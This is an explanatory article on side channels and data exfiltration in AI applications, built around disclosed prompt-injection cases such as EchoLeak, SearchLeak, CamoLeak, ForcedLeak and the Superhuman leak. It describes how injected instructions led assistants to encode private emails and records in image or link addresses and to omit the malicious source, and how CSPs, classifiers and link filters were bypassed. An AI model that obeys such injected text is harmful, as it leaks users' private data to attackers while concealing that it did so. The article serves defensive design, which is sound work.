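# Designing AI applications to limit side channels through safe output formats and restrictive defaults

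## What a side channel is in an AI application

A side channel leaks information through a by-product of a system's operation, such as the size of a message, the time a reply takes, or a request that a program makes on its own to show a picture. AI applications, which combine a language model with search, a display and often tools, have many side channels. They handle private material, their answers vary in length and speed with the content, and browsers and other programs act on those answers automatically. An outsider can therefore learn something private without access to the database that holds it.

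### One request, from mailbox to screen

Suppose a user has an assistant that can read her email, and she asks it when her insurer needs the missing claim form. Her question travels over an encrypted connection to the company that runs the assistant. Encryption hides the words, but anyone along the route, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can still see which service she is using, when she sent the question and roughly how long it was.

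The application then searches her mailbox and copies the matching messages into the prompt, next to her question. If this happens inside one company's systems, no outsider sees anything at this step. But anyone who knows her address can email her, and if the search returns that email, its text becomes part of the model's input.

Next the model computes an answer. To save work, some services store the computation for the start of a prompt in a prompt cache and reuse it when a later prompt starts the same way. Another customer of the same service can then infer from an unusually quick reply that someone has recently sent similar text. The model may also call a tool, for example to open a web page about claim deadlines. Whoever runs that page's server sees the request, including the full web address.

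Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chat products commonly stream the answer, sending each piece as the model generates it so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole response. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt this traffic can still record the sizes and timing of its packets and use a trained classifier to infer whether the conversation is about a chosen topic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post on the same research, lists earlier attacks that relied on the length of individual tokens, the timing of responses and the number of tokens in the output.

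The last step is displaying the answer, which usually contains light markup for headings, links and images. The browser turns this markup into a formatted page. If the markup includes an image, the browser fetches it from the address given, without the user clicking anything. The server that gets the request receives the full address, including any claim number written into it. A link sends the same information once the user clicks it.

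### Observed and outbound channels

These leaks are of two kinds. In an observed channel, an outsider only watches or times the system, for example by measuring packet sizes, the pace of the stream or how quickly a cache replies. The assistant is working as its developers intended. In an outbound channel, data that the model can see reaches an outsider, usually in a request that the application makes automatically, as with the image. The outsider normally has to influence what the model writes to cause this, because the model would not put a claim number in a stranger's web address by chance.

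Security writers do not agree on the vocabulary. NIST's *side channel*, from the US standards agency's 2025 terminology for attacks on machine learning, covers secrets that an attacker infers from a program's "non-functional characteristics", such as execution time or memory, or from incidental hardware effects such as power consumption. An older entry, NIST's *Side-Channel Attack*, is narrower still and concerns leakage from physical cryptosystems. Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) gives the simpler example of a login page that reveals which usernames have accounts by answering some failed logins with "unknown user" and others with "invalid password". Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) keeps to this older sense, and the first attack it lists is a timing attack. That attack, from Carlini and Nasr's *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language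 Model Inference* (2024), uses differences in response speed to infer some information about the content of encrypted conversations.

All of these are observed channels, and some writers reserve "side channel" for them. The outbound kind is usually called "exfiltration", a term that Willison (2025) uses in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* while doubting that many people understand it. Under the narrow usage, the image that leaks data is not a side channel, because its web address is a functional output. The wider usage has a practical basis. A developer who turns on image display means to show pictures, and the route this opens for data to reach strangers is a by-product, just as packet sizes are a by-product of streaming.

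Microsoft (2025) describes a borderline case, a "covert channel" in which an attacker gets the model either to call a tool or not to call it, and learns one bit of a secret from the tool's visible effect. The case belongs with the outbound channels because the attacker steers the model into encoding the secret, even though the attacker receives no message and only observes.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

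An outsider can steer the model by sending the user an email. In a prompt injection, the model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if the user had given them. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Microsoft calls it *indirect* prompt injection when the attacker is someone other than the user, and notes that the text can be white on a white background in the message. The attack needs no special file format, because the application joins the user's question and the retrieved emails into a single sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably tell from that sequence whose instructions to follow. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker doesn't want it to say. He thinks developers who confuse the two dismiss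 prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when it puts their own users' data at risk.

*EchoLeak* (2025) documents a case in a production system that began with one email and leaked data through an automatically fetched image.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that allows an injected instruction to lead to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that can carry data out. An email assistant has the first two almost by definition, since a mailbox contains private data and receives messages from strangers. The assistant can't work without the private data. Restricting it to trusted senders would remove much of its use, and a trusted sender may forward somebody else's text anyway. External communication is easier to restrict, because the assistant can read out a deadline without loading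 an image from an unknown server.

Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, says the path by which data leaves is generally the easiest of the three to remove. His 2025 essay names fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and says that vendors quickly fixed almost all of the attacks he has collected, usually by closing that path. This is one observer's tally, and a quick fix may be incomplete, but it shows what vendors were able to repair quickly.

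The main reason to target the third element is that doing so does not depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Telling the model to ignore commands in emails and using a classifier to detect them are both probabilistic. Willison has remarked that 95% is a failing grade in web security. For example, if a classifier catches 95% of malicious emails and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends twenty variants has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker can do better by studying what worked.

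Suppose instead that the page showing the answer cannot load outside images. Even if the model follows the injected instructions and writes an image address containing the claim number, the browser sends nothing. A rule in ordinary code blocks the image, whether or not an injection caused the model to write the address.

The guarantee covers only the channels that the developer has thought of and closed, and Willison calls the ways in which a tool might send data out almost limitless. An injected instruction can also do harm without leaking anything, for instance by putting a false deadline in the summary or, if the assistant can send messages, by sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. For actions that an application cannot forbid outright, Microsoft asks the user. Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, but the user must approve and send it, which is less convenient but replaces the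 model's judgement with the user's. The trifecta also doesn't cover observed channels, which require only private data and somebody watching, with no untrusted content or extra request.

### How much a channel can carry

An application that must send or show something cannot close every path, so it helps to know how much information a path can carry. If an outsider can tell K different events apart per request, the best possible encoding assigns a different message to each event. Identifying one of K messages takes log₂ K bits, so **each request carries at most log₂ K bits**. This maximum is the channel capacity.

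Smith proves in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that the capacity of a deterministic program equals the logarithm of the number of its possible outputs. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, apply the same count to real C code. Measuring a leak exactly was computationally infeasible for secrets of more than a few bits, so they checked only whether the number of possible outputs exceeded a set limit. They proved that the official patch removed the leak for three of the four Linux kernel flaws in their results.

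| What the outsider can tell apart in one request | K | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant called a tool | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which one of 8 fixed images the page loaded | 8 | 3 bits |
| One of 4 answer sizes together with one of 8 reply times | 32 | 5 bits |
| 2,000 free characters in a web address, from a 64-symbol alphabet | 64²⁰⁰⁰ | 12,000 bits |

In the last row, each character can take 64 values and so carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, which gives 12,000 bits for 2,000 characters. That is 1,500 bytes, or about 250 words of plain English, so one image request could quite possibly carry the insurer's whole letter. Replacing the free address with a choice among eight fixed images cuts the capacity by a factor of 4,000, and the user still sees pictures.

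The figure is per request, so twenty images from the set of eight, loaded one after another, carry up to 60 bits. Smith points out that two one-bit channels can also behave very differently over time. Someone guessing a password learns "right" or "wrong" and usually eliminates one candidate per try. Someone who learns whether the secret is above or below a chosen value can halve the candidates each time, and twenty such answers identify one value among 1,048,576. A model that can see the secret and follows an attacker's instructions can answer these above-or-below questions. An application that limits K therefore also needs to limit the number of requests.

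Capacity is an upper limit on leakage, and the actual leakage may be far lower. Checking one guess against a random 64-bit password has a capacity of one bit, but by Heusser and Malacaria's calculation it leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "wrong". Designers still shouldn't rely on averages, because a program with a low average leak can sometimes reveal the whole secret. Smith constructs a program that prints its secret in full when the number is divisible by eight and otherwise prints only a 1. For a 64-bit secret, the average leak is 8.2 bits, but one time in eight the attacker learns everything. Counting the distinguishable outputs gives about 61 bits, which is a much better warning of that risk.

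Noise, such as irregular network delay, can reduce what an outsider learns but never raises it above log₂ K bits. Intel cautions against relying on noise, since better networks may later remove it. Even a leak of a few bits can still be harmful, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a user is asking about a particular illness.

### Formats, defaults and layers

Designers have three main ways of keeping K small. A **safe output format** cannot trigger requests or reveal lengths, or can do so only within a known limit. Examples are plain text without images and answers padded with extra data to hide their true length. A **restrictive default** is a setting that blocks a capability until someone deliberately allows it. It is often an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others. A website can send the browser an allowlist in its content security policy (CSP), a header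 that specifies where the browser may load images, scripts and other resources from. A network can apply one to egress, the traffic leaving a system. A **protective layer** is a component outside the model that checks, rewrites or blocks what passes through it, such as a filter that strips image markup from an answer before display.

The three overlap, since a default needs some component to enforce it, and a layer can be as fallible as the model if it relies on guessing intentions. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine probabilistic and deterministic measures. It also warns that these measures add complexity, slow responses, and can block legitimate actions when a detector misfires.

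Restrictive defaults are much older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protection mechanisms on shared computers, and credited the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. The principle is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a developer forgets to put the company's own image server on an allowlist, the logos disappear and someone complains the same day. If the developer instead keeps a list of forbidden servers and forgets one, the page looks normal while data leaks to that server. The principle doesn't protect against permissions that someone granted deliberately but shouldn't have, and a destination on an allowlist may turn out to accept data from anyone.

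## What a chat page may load: Salesforce Agentforce, Superhuman and third-party trackers

A language model's answer reaches the browser as text. Most chat products have the model write Markdown, a notation in which asterisks make words bold and a short pattern of brackets produces a link or an image. Code in the page then converts the Markdown to HTML, the language of web pages. If the email assistant follows an injected instruction to add an image, the leak proceeds like this:

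1. The model writes the Markdown pattern for an image, which consists of a caption and a web address. It puts the claim number at the end of the address, after a question mark, where addresses normally carry extra data such as search terms.
2. A program called a renderer replaces the pattern with an HTML image element and copies the address into it unchanged.
3. The browser requests the picture from that address, as it does for every image on every page, because nobody wants to click on each logo to see it.
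4. The server usually writes the full address to a log, which its owner can read.

The server has the data as soon as the request arrives, so it doesn't need to return a picture. Willison calls this "Markdown exfiltration" and describes it as a common form of data theft from chatbots.

### How a content security policy restricts the page

A content security policy, or CSP, can stop the browser before it sends the request. A chat page that needs nothing from other companies could use this one:

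```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'self';
  style-src 'self'; img-src 'self'; connect-src 'self'
```

Each directive names a type of resource and its permitted sources. The value `'self'` means the site's own address, and `'none'` means no source.

- `default-src` applies to every type of resource that has no directive of its own, such as fonts, video and embedded pages. CentralCSP, a vendor of CSP tools, notes that a more specific directive overrides it. With `'none'` as the fallback, the policy is fail-safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.
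- `script-src` controls where JavaScript may come from. Under this policy the browser also refuses scripts written directly into the page, for instance by an answer whose HTML the renderer failed to clean.
- `img-src` controls images. This directive blocks the leak in the example, because the attacker's server isn't the site's own.
- `connect-src` controls the requests that scripts make while the page is open. The reference site *Content Security Policy (CSP)* lists `fetch()` and WebSocket among them, the usual means by which a chat page sends a question and receives the streamed answer.

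The remaining directive, `style-src`, lets the page load its own style sheets. When the browser blocks an image, the user sees a broken picture.

According to CentralCSP, a CSP cannot cover navigation to another page or WebRTC, a technology for direct connections between browsers. A link with the claim number in its address therefore still sends that number to the linked site if the user clicks it.

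The browser also checks only where a request is going, not who controls the server today or what the server does with the text after the question mark in the URL. At Salesforce and Superhuman, data leaked even though the browser enforced the policy as written.

### Salesforce Agentforce: a permitted domain that anyone could buy

Companies keep customer records in Salesforce, and its Agentforce product adds AI agents that read those records and draft replies. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature gives a company a public web form that sends visitors' enquiries straight into its records. An outsider can therefore write text that an agent will later read.

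The security firm Noma tried this in July 2025. Its researchers hid instructions in the form's description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, while the name fields accepted 40 or 80 (Noma's report, reposted as *ForcedLeak* by Nytro, 2025). When an employee later asked Agentforce to check the enquiry and answer its questions, the agent also followed the hidden instructions. It collected the email addresses of other people in the records and wrote an image URL that contained them.

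Salesforce's policy should have blocked that image. Its `img-src` directive listed 22 domains or domain patterns, most of them belonging to Salesforce or to Slack, which Salesforce owns. One was my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5 and set up a server there to log requests, and the browser sent it the addresses as it would to any other Salesforce site. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw on the standard scale.

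The list also permitted every address under amazonaws.com, where any customer of Amazon's cloud can host files, so an attacker might not have needed to buy a domain. Noma does not describe any attempt to use that entry.

Salesforce recovered the domain and, by Willison's account, audited and corrected the policy before adding a check on what its agents write. The check prevents an agent from writing or calling any outside address that a customer's administrator has not approved in Trusted URLs, an existing list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* gives 8 September 2025 as the start of enforcement, about two weeks before Noma published its findings.

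According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the Salesforce web app replaces every unapproved address with a fixed placeholder before it displays an answer. It does this for Markdown images, links, and addresses inside HTML or style rules. The browser then has no unapproved address to request and the user has none to click, so this check also covers the links that a CSP does not block.

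The restriction creates extra work for administrators and makes the agent less useful until they have done it. Answers that point to a feedback form or another company's documentation lose those links until someone approves the domain. According to Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*, a manual for an earlier release, approving an address also adds it to the page's CSP, with image loading switched on by default, so an administrator who only wants agents to link to a partner's site also lets the page load images from it. TechNadu adds that the approval applies to the customer's whole Salesforce installation, including parts that have nothing to do with agents. PromptArmor advises administrators to switch image loading off unless they need it, and to avoid wildcard entries that cover sites where outsiders can post content.

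According to the manual, Salesforce also includes its own addresses in every directive, without showing them as trusted URLs. The lapsed domain was probably one of these. If so, even a careful customer could not have removed it, and the fix depended on Salesforce keeping track of its own registrations.

Choosing safe entries is difficult even with full control of the list. A newer Salesforce agent removes unapproved addresses by default. Salesforce's instructions for it, *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, use docs.google.com as the example address, a domain that Superhuman had also permitted.

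### Superhuman: a permitted domain that stores what it receives

Superhuman Mail is an email program with an assistant that can search and summarise the inbox. Its CSP blocked images from unknown servers but allowed them from docs.google.com, a Google domain in no danger of lapsing. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows that an attacker could still send data out through this domain, because Google hosts its online forms there and anyone with a Google account can create one. A form's owner can make links with answers already filled in, and opening such a link submits the answers.

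A browser uses the same type of request to open a link and to fetch an image. By convention, this request retrieves data without changing anything on the server, so a developer who adds a domain to a list of allowed image sources has little reason to expect that the domain will store data. But this domain accepted form submissions through such requests. An injected instruction in an email made the assistant use a form link as an image address, with the contents of other emails as the answers. The browser submitted the form as soon as it displayed the summary.

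The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail and didn't need to open the attacker's message. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails from one answer, including financial, legal and medical material, and in another test parts of more than 40 emails. This much could leak because a domain allowlist restricts only the domain a request goes to, so the rest of the address can carry as much data as it could without the list.

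PromptArmor reported the problem on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday, released a first fix the next day, and released more fixes up to 11 January 2026. Some of these fixes addressed routes that didn't involve Google's domain. In Superhuman Go, a related assistant that works alongside web pages, an image could load directly from the attacker's server. In the mail program, the assistant's web search could open any address, and a page's CSP doesn't restrict what an assistant fetches by other means.

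Large shared domains have caused this problem since chatbots first gained access to private documents. In 2023, as Willison recounts in *Hacking Google Bard*, Google restricted images in its Bard chatbot to its own domains, but any user could write small programs that ran on one of those domains and recorded incoming requests. The attack in *EchoLeak* also depended on a Microsoft domain that the policy permitted. In April 2026 PromptArmor reported the same Google Form route in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI has since closed it. It is safer to judge a new domain by whether a stranger can receive data there, which is possible on most large hosting and document services.

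### Image proxies

An application can show pictures from all over the web by fetching them through an image proxy, a server of its own that retrieves each picture and passes it on. The browser then contacts only the proxy, so `img-src` needs only one entry. But a simple proxy doesn't prevent this leak, because it still has to request the picture from the outside server, and that request includes the full address with the claim number.

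GitHub uses a stricter design called Camo, a proxy that fetches a picture only if the proxy address carries a valid signature from GitHub. A model cannot compute the signature for a new address it composes, so the proxy does not fetch the picture.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a way around this in GitHub's Copilot Chat. The researcher had GitHub generate a valid address for each letter and symbol in advance, then put these addresses in the injected text. Copilot spelled out the secret as a sequence of invisible one-pixel images, and each request to the researcher's server stood for one character, so a 40-character access key takes 40 images. The signatures limited each request to one character instead of thousands, but nothing limited the number of requests.

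Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat on 14 August 2025. A proxy could also avoid the problem by fetching each picture once, when it creates the signed address, and then serving only its stored copy. The outside server would then receive no request when the answer appears, but the proxy's operator would have to store far more pictures than users view.

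### Trackers that the site itself installed

Chat pages also leak content without any attacker, through scripts from other companies that the site's developers added on purpose. These trackers, which are common across the web, count visitors, measure whether an advert led to a sign-up, or record a visit so that the developers can replay it later. The same kind of script that reports which shoes a visitor looked at on a shop's page can report what a user has written on a chat page.

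In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) at Stony Brook University measured this on 42 chatbot sites in May 2026. They created accounts and accepted all cookies. On the general-purpose sites, they asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and switched between the two conversations. On the education, health and law sites, they asked one ordinary question and one sensitive question, for example about anxiety and medication. They recorded every outgoing request and searched it for the exact question and the conversation title the site had generated. They excluded requests to companies that only deliver files, process payments or manage consent banners.

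They found that 21 sites sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's question word for word.

| | General-purpose sites | Education, health and law |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 25 | 17 |
| Sent the conversation title to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the exact question to a tracker | 4 | 5 |
| Average requests per question | 540 | 353 |
| Of these, to trackers | 118 (22%) | 140 (40%) |
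| Leaked conversation content and also sent the user's email address to a third party | 11 | 8 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

A company that receives both the email address and the conversation can link the question to a named person. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation title and email address in the same request. A few other sites sent them separately without a common identifier, so the recipient could only infer a link from clues such as the user's IP address. Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70% of the tracker requests from the general-purpose sites.

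To find out how the text got into these requests, the team repeated the test on nine of the general-purpose sites in a modified browser that logs every operation a script performs. On eight of them, scripts had read the page title shown on the browser tab, where many chatbots put a summary of the user's question. You.com put the question itself in the page's address, which trackers routinely record, so Google received it in an average of 92 requests per question. Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool, reads a page's visible text and form fields. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it captured the question from the input box before the site had generated a title.

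Six of the nine sites leaked as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine leaked when the user reopened an older conversation, because the trackers treat each switch between chats as a visit to a new page. Testing only the first question would have missed the leaks on three sites.

A CSP doesn't prevent any of this. `script-src` determines whether the browser may run a tracker's code, but once the code runs, it has the same access to the page as the site's own code, including to text the tracker doesn't need. The site also has to permit the tracker's server as a destination so that the tracker can send its statistics, and the browser can't distinguish a visit count from a medical question in the same request. Bekos and colleagues counted 66 third-party domains in You.com's policy, 57 in QuillBot's and 56 in Claude's. The counts show how much a site's policy can permit, though Bekos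 and colleagues point out that an entry doesn't prove that a company collects anything.

CentralCSP's *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser* describes an experimental header that would put all of a page's permitted destinations in a single list. The header would make an unintended connection harder to overlook, but a tracker whose server is on the list could still send any data it had read.

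These figures describe a user in the eastern United States with a free account who accepts every cookie, and the team ran only one session for each type of account. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks varied some of these conditions and examined nine large web services and eight of their Android apps. All nine services used at least one advertising or tracking company, and the group counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, questions or screenshots. Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies, so refusing those cookies reduces the exposure.

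The same study shows that several services made conversations available at permanent links without checking who opened them, so a tracker that received only the link could read the whole conversation. Searching outgoing requests for the user's words would not catch this leak, because the link is a short string of characters that doesn't contain them.

### What each restriction costs

| Restriction | What the site gives up | What can still leak |
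|---|---|---|
| No images in answers | Photos, charts and search thumbnails | Links that the user clicks, and anything trackers read |
| Images from the site's own domain only | Pictures that the site hasn't stored itself | Data sent to any address on that domain where outsiders can collect it |
| Image proxy with signed addresses | The cost of running the proxy, and of storage if it keeps copies | One choice among prepared images per request |
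| No third-party scripts on conversation pages | Ready-made usage statistics, session replays and advertising data | Image requests, and anything the site's own servers pass on |

Turning images off is the simplest of these to build and the easiest to check. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that disables images and clickable links in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. An assistant that answers questions from a mailbox loses little without images, because most of its answers are text. A shopping or travel assistant loses much more. Allowing images only from the site's own domain is a reasonable compromise for these assistants if the domain serves a fixed set of pictures and nothing that users have uploaded or programmed. A signed proxy suits products that need pictures from anywhere, but CamoLeak suggests that it also needs a limit on images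 per answer.

Users lose nothing when trackers are removed from conversation pages, and several companies have shown that a chat service can run without them. During Bekos and colleagues' study, ChatGPT and Grok dropped the trackers that had been receiving conversation content. Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, found third parties on 17 of 20 popular chatbots, but in the private modes that some offer, no third party received the user's identity or any conversation content.

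A site that wants to keep its trackers can reduce the leak by giving every conversation the same page title and keeping questions out of page addresses. That would have removed most of what the scripts in the Stony Brook tests picked up, though not the page text that Clarity collected. The site can also restrict trackers to its advertising and sign-up pages. But many chat products change their content without loading a new page, so a script that starts on the sign-up page is still running when the user types the first question. The separation works only if the conversation opens as a new page with its own policy.

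## Cleaning the answer before it is displayed: Microsoft 365 Copilot

A content security policy acts when the browser is about to send a request. An application can also act earlier and remove links and images from the answer before it reaches the page. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other workplace programs, does both. It answers questions using an employee's email, files, calendar and chats, so an outsider who gets data out of it can obtain almost anything the employee can read. Security researchers got past its defences in 2025 with an attack called EchoLeak and again in 2026 with one called SearchLeak. Both attacks worked partly because of how Copilot cleaned its answers.

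### EchoLeak: one email and four defences

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed its fix in May and disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. That day, Goldman (2025) reported it in *Fortune* as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve that email. But Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack he had seen in a dozen products. Microsoft says no customers were affected.

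Copilot had more protection than most of those products. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs got past four defences in turn.

Microsoft checks incoming text with a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. Aim Labs addressed the instructions in its attack email to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the email looked like ordinary office mail. Ravia points out that developers have few realistic injections to train on. More training data might not solve the problem, because a request to a colleague and a request to a model can use the same words. The email was also long and repeated its instructions under headings on onboarding, leave of absence and other staff matters, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it for a range of questions.

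**Link redaction.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. But Markdown has more than one way to write a link:

```
[claim form](ADDRESS)

[claim form][form]
[form]: ADDRESS
```

The inline notation at the top puts the address directly after the caption. The reference notation below it uses a label and defines the address elsewhere in the text. Microsoft's filter removed inline links but did not recognise reference links, while the program that displayed the answer rendered both. A link with private data in its address therefore appeared in the chat, and clicking it would have sent the data to the attacker.

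An exclamation mark in front of a Markdown link turns it into an image. Copilot applied the same filter to images as to links, with the same gap. Browsers load images without a click.

The page's content security policy would still have stopped the browser from loading a picture from the attacker's server. According to Ravia, the policy's `img-src` directive listed 29 domains or patterns, nearly all of them Microsoft's. Redirecting the browser from a permitted page would not have helped, because the browser also checks the new destination against the policy. Aim Labs needed a permitted server that would contact the attacker's server itself.

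It found a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, that fetches an outside page to embed it. An attack through this function worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A preview service in Teams fetched any address it received and required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the private data in the address.

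The email also included a request that its "recipient" never mention it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. The victim saw at most a broken image.

Three of these four defences were ordinary code, but the code did not recognise every form of link, and the developers did not know everything a permitted domain could do.

According to the case study *EchoLeak*, Microsoft has since begun to strip reference-style links and images from outside content before the model reads it. This prevents Copilot from copying a ready-made link out of an email. But a model can also compose a link from a plain-language description, so the application still has to check the output.

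### Parsing the answer instead of searching it

Copilot's filter searched the answer for text that looked like a link. Ravia lists three variants of the reference notation that got through, and a developer who adds a pattern for each of them must also think of every other notation that the display program accepts. A sanitiser, the part of an application that removes dangerous content, can avoid this by working on the structure of the answer:

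1. A parser reads the Markdown and builds a tree. A paragraph, for example, may contain some text, a bold phrase and a link.
2. The sanitiser goes through the tree and keeps only the types of element on a list, such as paragraphs, headings, lists, tables and bold text.
3. If the list includes links, the sanitiser compares each destination with an allowlist. When a destination isn't on it, the caption stays as ordinary text and the address disappears.
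4. A renderer writes new HTML from what remains of the tree. It replaces angle brackets and other special characters in the text with codes that the browser displays but does not act on.

Step 1 turns inline links and reference links into the same kind of element, so the check in step 3 works however the model wrote the link. The sanitiser drops any element that isn't on the list, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to text. If a later version of the display program supports a new notation, such as one for embedded video, the sanitiser drops the new element too.

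Step 4 prevents two parsers from reading the same answer differently. If the sanitiser approves the tree but the application then displays the model's original text, a second parser interprets that text and may find a link that the sanitiser didn't. Markdown can also contain HTML, so a sanitiser that handles Markdown carefully but passes HTML through unchanged still lets an image tag reach the browser. The sanitiser should therefore treat all HTML in an answer as plain text.

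*EchoLeak* also recommends a "safe Markdown subset" and a check on every answer before display. In one place, though, its subset includes plain images, which would still trigger the automatic request unless the application also checks each image's address. In a table, *EchoLeak* predicts that checking the output format would stop the reference-link trick but not automatically loaded images. This prediction holds only if the permitted format includes images, and the study includes no experiments.

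Parsing adds little work because developers can use existing libraries. The method mostly inconveniences users, who lose links to unapproved sites. Like a content security policy, it also depends on a well-chosen allowlist.

### SearchLeak: a safeguard that ran too late

*SearchLeak* (2026), published by the security firm Varonis on 15 June, describes a different error in the same product, this time in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The page accepts a question as part of its web address, so a link can open it with a search already entered. Copilot treated this text as a prompt and followed any instructions in it. An attacker could therefore send an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and a single click would start the attack. The search results did not need to contain a malicious email.

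In Varonis' demonstration, the instructions made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into an image address. Some subject lines contain login codes. Copilot wrote the image as an HTML tag. As a defence, Microsoft displayed the answer as program code, so that the browser would show the tag as text instead of loading the image. Marking text as code in HTML only changes how it looks, so Microsoft presumably also replaced the angle brackets.

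Copilot applied this step only when the model had finished writing. Until then, it added each piece of the answer to the page as live HTML:

1. The model writes the image tag, and Copilot passes it to the page.
2. The browser requests the image immediately.
3. The model finishes, and Copilot converts the whole answer to harmless text.

The request had already been sent by step 3. The content security policy still blocked requests to the attacker's server, so the image address pointed to Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing's search-by-image function fetches a picture from the address it is given, and that fetch delivered the subject line to the attacker.

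Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and, as The Next Web reports, rated it critical on its own scale. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), Microsoft scored it only 6.5 on the standard ten-point scale because the victim has to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it assumed that the attack needed no user interaction.

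An Ars Technica account reposted on SoylentNews attributes SearchLeak to models' inability to tell a user's instructions from anyone else's, which leaves vendors to build "ad hoc guardrails" that limit the consequences. That inability explains why Copilot wrote the image tag, but the tag caused harm because two ordinary steps ran in the wrong order. Microsoft could correct the order without improving the model.

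### Cleaning a streamed answer

Varonis concludes that an application must sanitise at the moment of display, not afterwards. Streaming makes this harder because a sanitiser works best on a complete answer, and streaming displays the answer before it is complete. In the reference notation, the address may come at the end of the answer, so when the caption arrives, the application doesn't yet know where the link leads, or even that it is a link.

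Developers can resolve the conflict in several ways:

| Method | What the user sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer until the model has finished, then sanitise it | Nothing, then the complete answer | A long wait |
| Show plain text during streaming and add formatting at the end | Asterisks and brackets for a few seconds | The layout jumps when the answer is complete |
| Parse and sanitise again whenever a new piece arrives | Formatted text that grows steadily | More complicated code |

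The wait can be long. A model that produces 50 tokens a second takes 12 seconds to write a 600-token answer. This may be acceptable for a report that the user will read later, but it is irritating in a conversation.

The simplest safe choice is to display the answer as plain text while it streams. Scripts can insert a string into a page as text or as HTML, and a string inserted as text never triggers a request, even if it contains a complete image tag. SearchLeak would have failed if Copilot had inserted the unfinished answer as text.

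With the third method, each time new text arrives, the application parses everything it has received so far, removes what isn't permitted and displays the result. An unfinished link remains ordinary text. Once its address arrives, the parser recognises the link and checks the destination before the user can click it. If a 600-token answer arrives one token at a time, the parser reads about 180,000 tokens in total, or roughly 720 kilobytes at four characters per token, which is little work for a phone or laptop. The safeguard holds only if the application checks every version of the answer before displaying it, including versions that appear for a tenth of a second.

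A sanitiser can also cause a leak. If it uses the browser to turn a string of HTML into elements, the browser may start loading an image as soon as its element exists, even if the script never adds it to the visible page. Browsers provide a separate, inactive kind of document where this can be done without loading images. The difference isn't visible on screen, so tests should also record the page's network requests while an answer is streaming.

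### Permitted domains that fetch on request

The policy that Ravia printed in 2025 already permitted Bing and all its subdomains, so anyone who read the EchoLeak report could have looked for a Bing function that behaved like the one in Teams. Varonis reported one a year later. Microsoft's fix evidently did not cover every permitted service that could relay a request.

In the Superhuman case, the permitted domain stored the data for the attacker to collect, whereas Teams and Bing forwarded it. Web developers call the underlying flaw server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes someone else's server send a request to a destination the attacker chooses.

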